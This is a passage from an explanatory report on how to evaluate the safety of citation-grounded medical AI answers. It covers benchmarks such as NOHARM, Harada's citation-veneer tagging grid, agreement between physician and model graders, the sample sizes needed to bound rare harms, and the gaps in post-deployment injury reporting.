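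They then gave seven Gemini models either the current edition or the outdated one. The current edition raised the share of answers that followed the new recommendation by an average of 15 percentage points. With the outdated edition, every model did worse than it had with no document. An answer that followed the outdated edition could have been fully faithful to it, so this test can expose grounded answers that give outdated advice. The altered-evidence tests by Mo and colleagues work similarly, but use false treatments instead of old ones.

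Bergamaschi and colleagues found a much lower rate of serious error than NOHARM did. They define a major deviation as a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening warning sign, and in every setup on their main benchmark, fewer than 1% of plans had one. NOHARM's lowest rate of potential severe harm was 2.9%. Its cases were hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and a single critical omission from a long list was enough to count as potential severe harm. The two studies also tested different models. A severe-harm rate for an AI system therefore means little without the definition of severe harm and the kind of case tested.

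Testers with little time can start with the recommendations that are most dangerous to get wrong. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) collected 32,155 guideline recommendations and used an automatic filter to find 6,632 that are safety-critical, meaning that omitting, delaying or mishandling one could lead to severe harm within hours or days.

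### Tagging cited answers

Harada (2026), in *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model*, proposes a simple way to record grounding and correctness together. Harada uses "citation veneer" for answers that look well sourced but contain wrong or unsupported content. The proposed audit grid gives each answer a tag of six letters, with a capital where the property is present:

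- C: the answer is correct
- E: the cited evidence supports it
- N: its numbers match the evidence
- H: it hedges
- O: it has decorative or promotional styling
- V: the evidence seems to support it, but it is incorrect (E without C)

A reviewer who sees the tag cEnhoV knows that the answer is supported but wrong. The V is the most useful part of the tag because a reviewer couldn't see that combination from separate averages for support and correctness.

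Harada tested the grid on 120 questions about an invented set of guidelines. In one set of answers, meant to imitate a system that answers in a hurry, 93.3% had support, 73.3% were correct and 25.8% received a V. In another set, meant to imitate careful checking, 3.3% received a V. The test shows that the tag works as a record, but it does not measure how often real systems fail, because Harada scripted the answers and labeled them alone.

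The grid also doesn't record severity, so a slightly wrong screening interval and a fatal dose both get a V. And it can miss the danger to the man on warfarin. If he doesn't mention the drug, "Ibuprofen relieves the pain of a sprain" matches the expected answer to his question, so the reviewer marks it C and not V. To catch the danger, the reviewer would have to count an answer as correct only if it is correct for him.

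### How reliable the judges are

All of these methods depend on someone's judgment, and physicians often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals, where a mistake could be especially dangerous.

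Disagreement was more common when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, with odds about 2.5 times as high as for questions with no uncertainty. True medical uncertainty made no difference. These results support giving the clinician the full case, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation was specific to the individual case, and the researchers couldn't predict it.

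NOHARM's physicians appear to have agreed much better, but they agreed more reliably on whether a patient should have a test than on how much harm would follow without it. Their ratings were concordant for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. However, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action count as concordant, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm.

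Model graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. On HealthBench, both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%. In deciding whether an answer included a listed action, NOHARM's grader reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.804 with physicians, compared with 0.784 between physicians. This is good evidence that a model can match an answer to a list, but it doesn't show that a model could have written the list, since physicians supplied the harm ratings.

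Bergamaschi and colleagues' grader rated 200 plans on a four-level severity scale and chose the same level as physicians for 89% of them. This figure is probably a little high, because the researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 200 plans. More importantly, if fewer than 1% of plans contain a major deviation, 200 plans would contain one or two at most. A grader could miss all of them and still agree with physicians 89% of the time.

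Model judges may also fail to account for the context that makes a grounded answer harmful. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of safety and found that they seldom changed their evaluations when the context didn't match their assumptions. A judge that rates ibuprofen as safe might still do so after reading that the patient takes warfarin. Anyone using a model judge should therefore test it on paired cases too, and check that its verdict changes.

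### How many answers to review

Even perfect judges need a large sample to rule out a rare harm. Suppose each answer has a probability *p* of being harmful. The chance that *n* independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no harmful answers among 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviewed answers with none found harmful. In Harada's small check on 12 public health questions, none of the careful answers was rated V, but the upper bound on the rate of V was still 24.3%.

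If reviewers find one harmful answer, they need to review about 4,700 answers in total, instead of 3,000, to support the same claim. If they find none but can recognize only 70% of harmful answers, they need to review about 4,300. Even 3,000 answers would take 1,500 hours if three physicians each spent ten minutes on every answer.

Variants of the same case add less than they seem to. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but they come from 100 cases, and the results for versions of one case are strongly correlated (between 0.5 and 0.85). A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per case and ρ is the correlation:

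- With ρ = 0.5: 1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 183
- With ρ = 0.85: 1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.85) ≈ 116

If a system made no severe errors on the 1,100 tasks, the upper bound on its severe error rate would therefore be roughly 2%, rather than the 0.3% given by 3/n.

A model can screen answers first so that physicians have fewer to review. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the model flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. Physicians would then review 9 harmful answers and about 500 harmless ones instead of all 10,000. But the model would miss one harmful answer, so physicians should also review a random sample of the answers it didn't flag.

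Testers can find failures faster by choosing dangerous questions on purpose, as paired tests do, so this method is better for developers who want to fix problems. But it can't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because that takes a random sample of real questions. To measure how often grounded answers are harmful, the sample must also contain enough fully supported answers, since only those count toward *n*.

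### Why real use yields little data

OpenEvidence has given 271 million real answers. If 1 in 1,000 had been harmful, that would be 271,000. But Zhao and colleagues found little safety evaluation in the few studies that tested medical retrieval systems prospectively, in clinical workflows or after deployment.

Injuries from AI answers may go unreported, partly because people may not connect the injury with the answer. The woman with the blood clot would tell the emergency doctor about her leg and her flight, but probably not about the AI answer that recommended a warm towel. If she did mention it, the doctor might have nowhere to report it. US law requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but that duty doesn't extend to a chatbot or search engine that isn't a device, or to clinical software that the Cures Act exempts. The answer may also be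 gone, since the same search can produce a different summary the next day.

Outside researchers usually can't inspect the companies' records either. Wu and colleagues had to ask companies for the automated access they needed to test the clinical tools. They also typed a subset of cases into the products by hand, and the results were worse than with automated access in every comparison they could make. The tests took place at different times, which may explain the difference, but researchers and doctors may also have been getting different answers.

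Trials in clinics can measure outcomes directly, and their results don't always match rubric scores. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which an AI system in primary care improved the quality of treatment plans but didn't significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

The remedies proposed in 2026 are mostly ways to improve testing. Wu and colleagues, who revised their paper that year, keep 70% of NOHARM's cases private so developers can't train on them, and publish a leaderboard. They ask for government support and suggest automated safety audits could become part of regulatory clearance. Zhao and colleagues recommend testing retrieval, support and safety separately before a system enters clinical work. Harada suggests hospitals retag answers whenever a developer changes the prompt or the retrieval, and continue after release.

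These proposals would catch many failures, but none would reveal what happened to a particular reader. The British charities' request for someone to monitor how AI health information affects patient safety comes closer. For this monitoring to work, companies would have to keep each answer with its question, its retrieved passages and the system version, and give an outside body access to these records when a patient or doctor reports an injury. A reviewer could then apply the three-part test to the answer the person read. Reviewers still couldn't calculate the rate of injury from these reports, because many injuries would go unreported, but they would learn which failures to look for in the next random sample.
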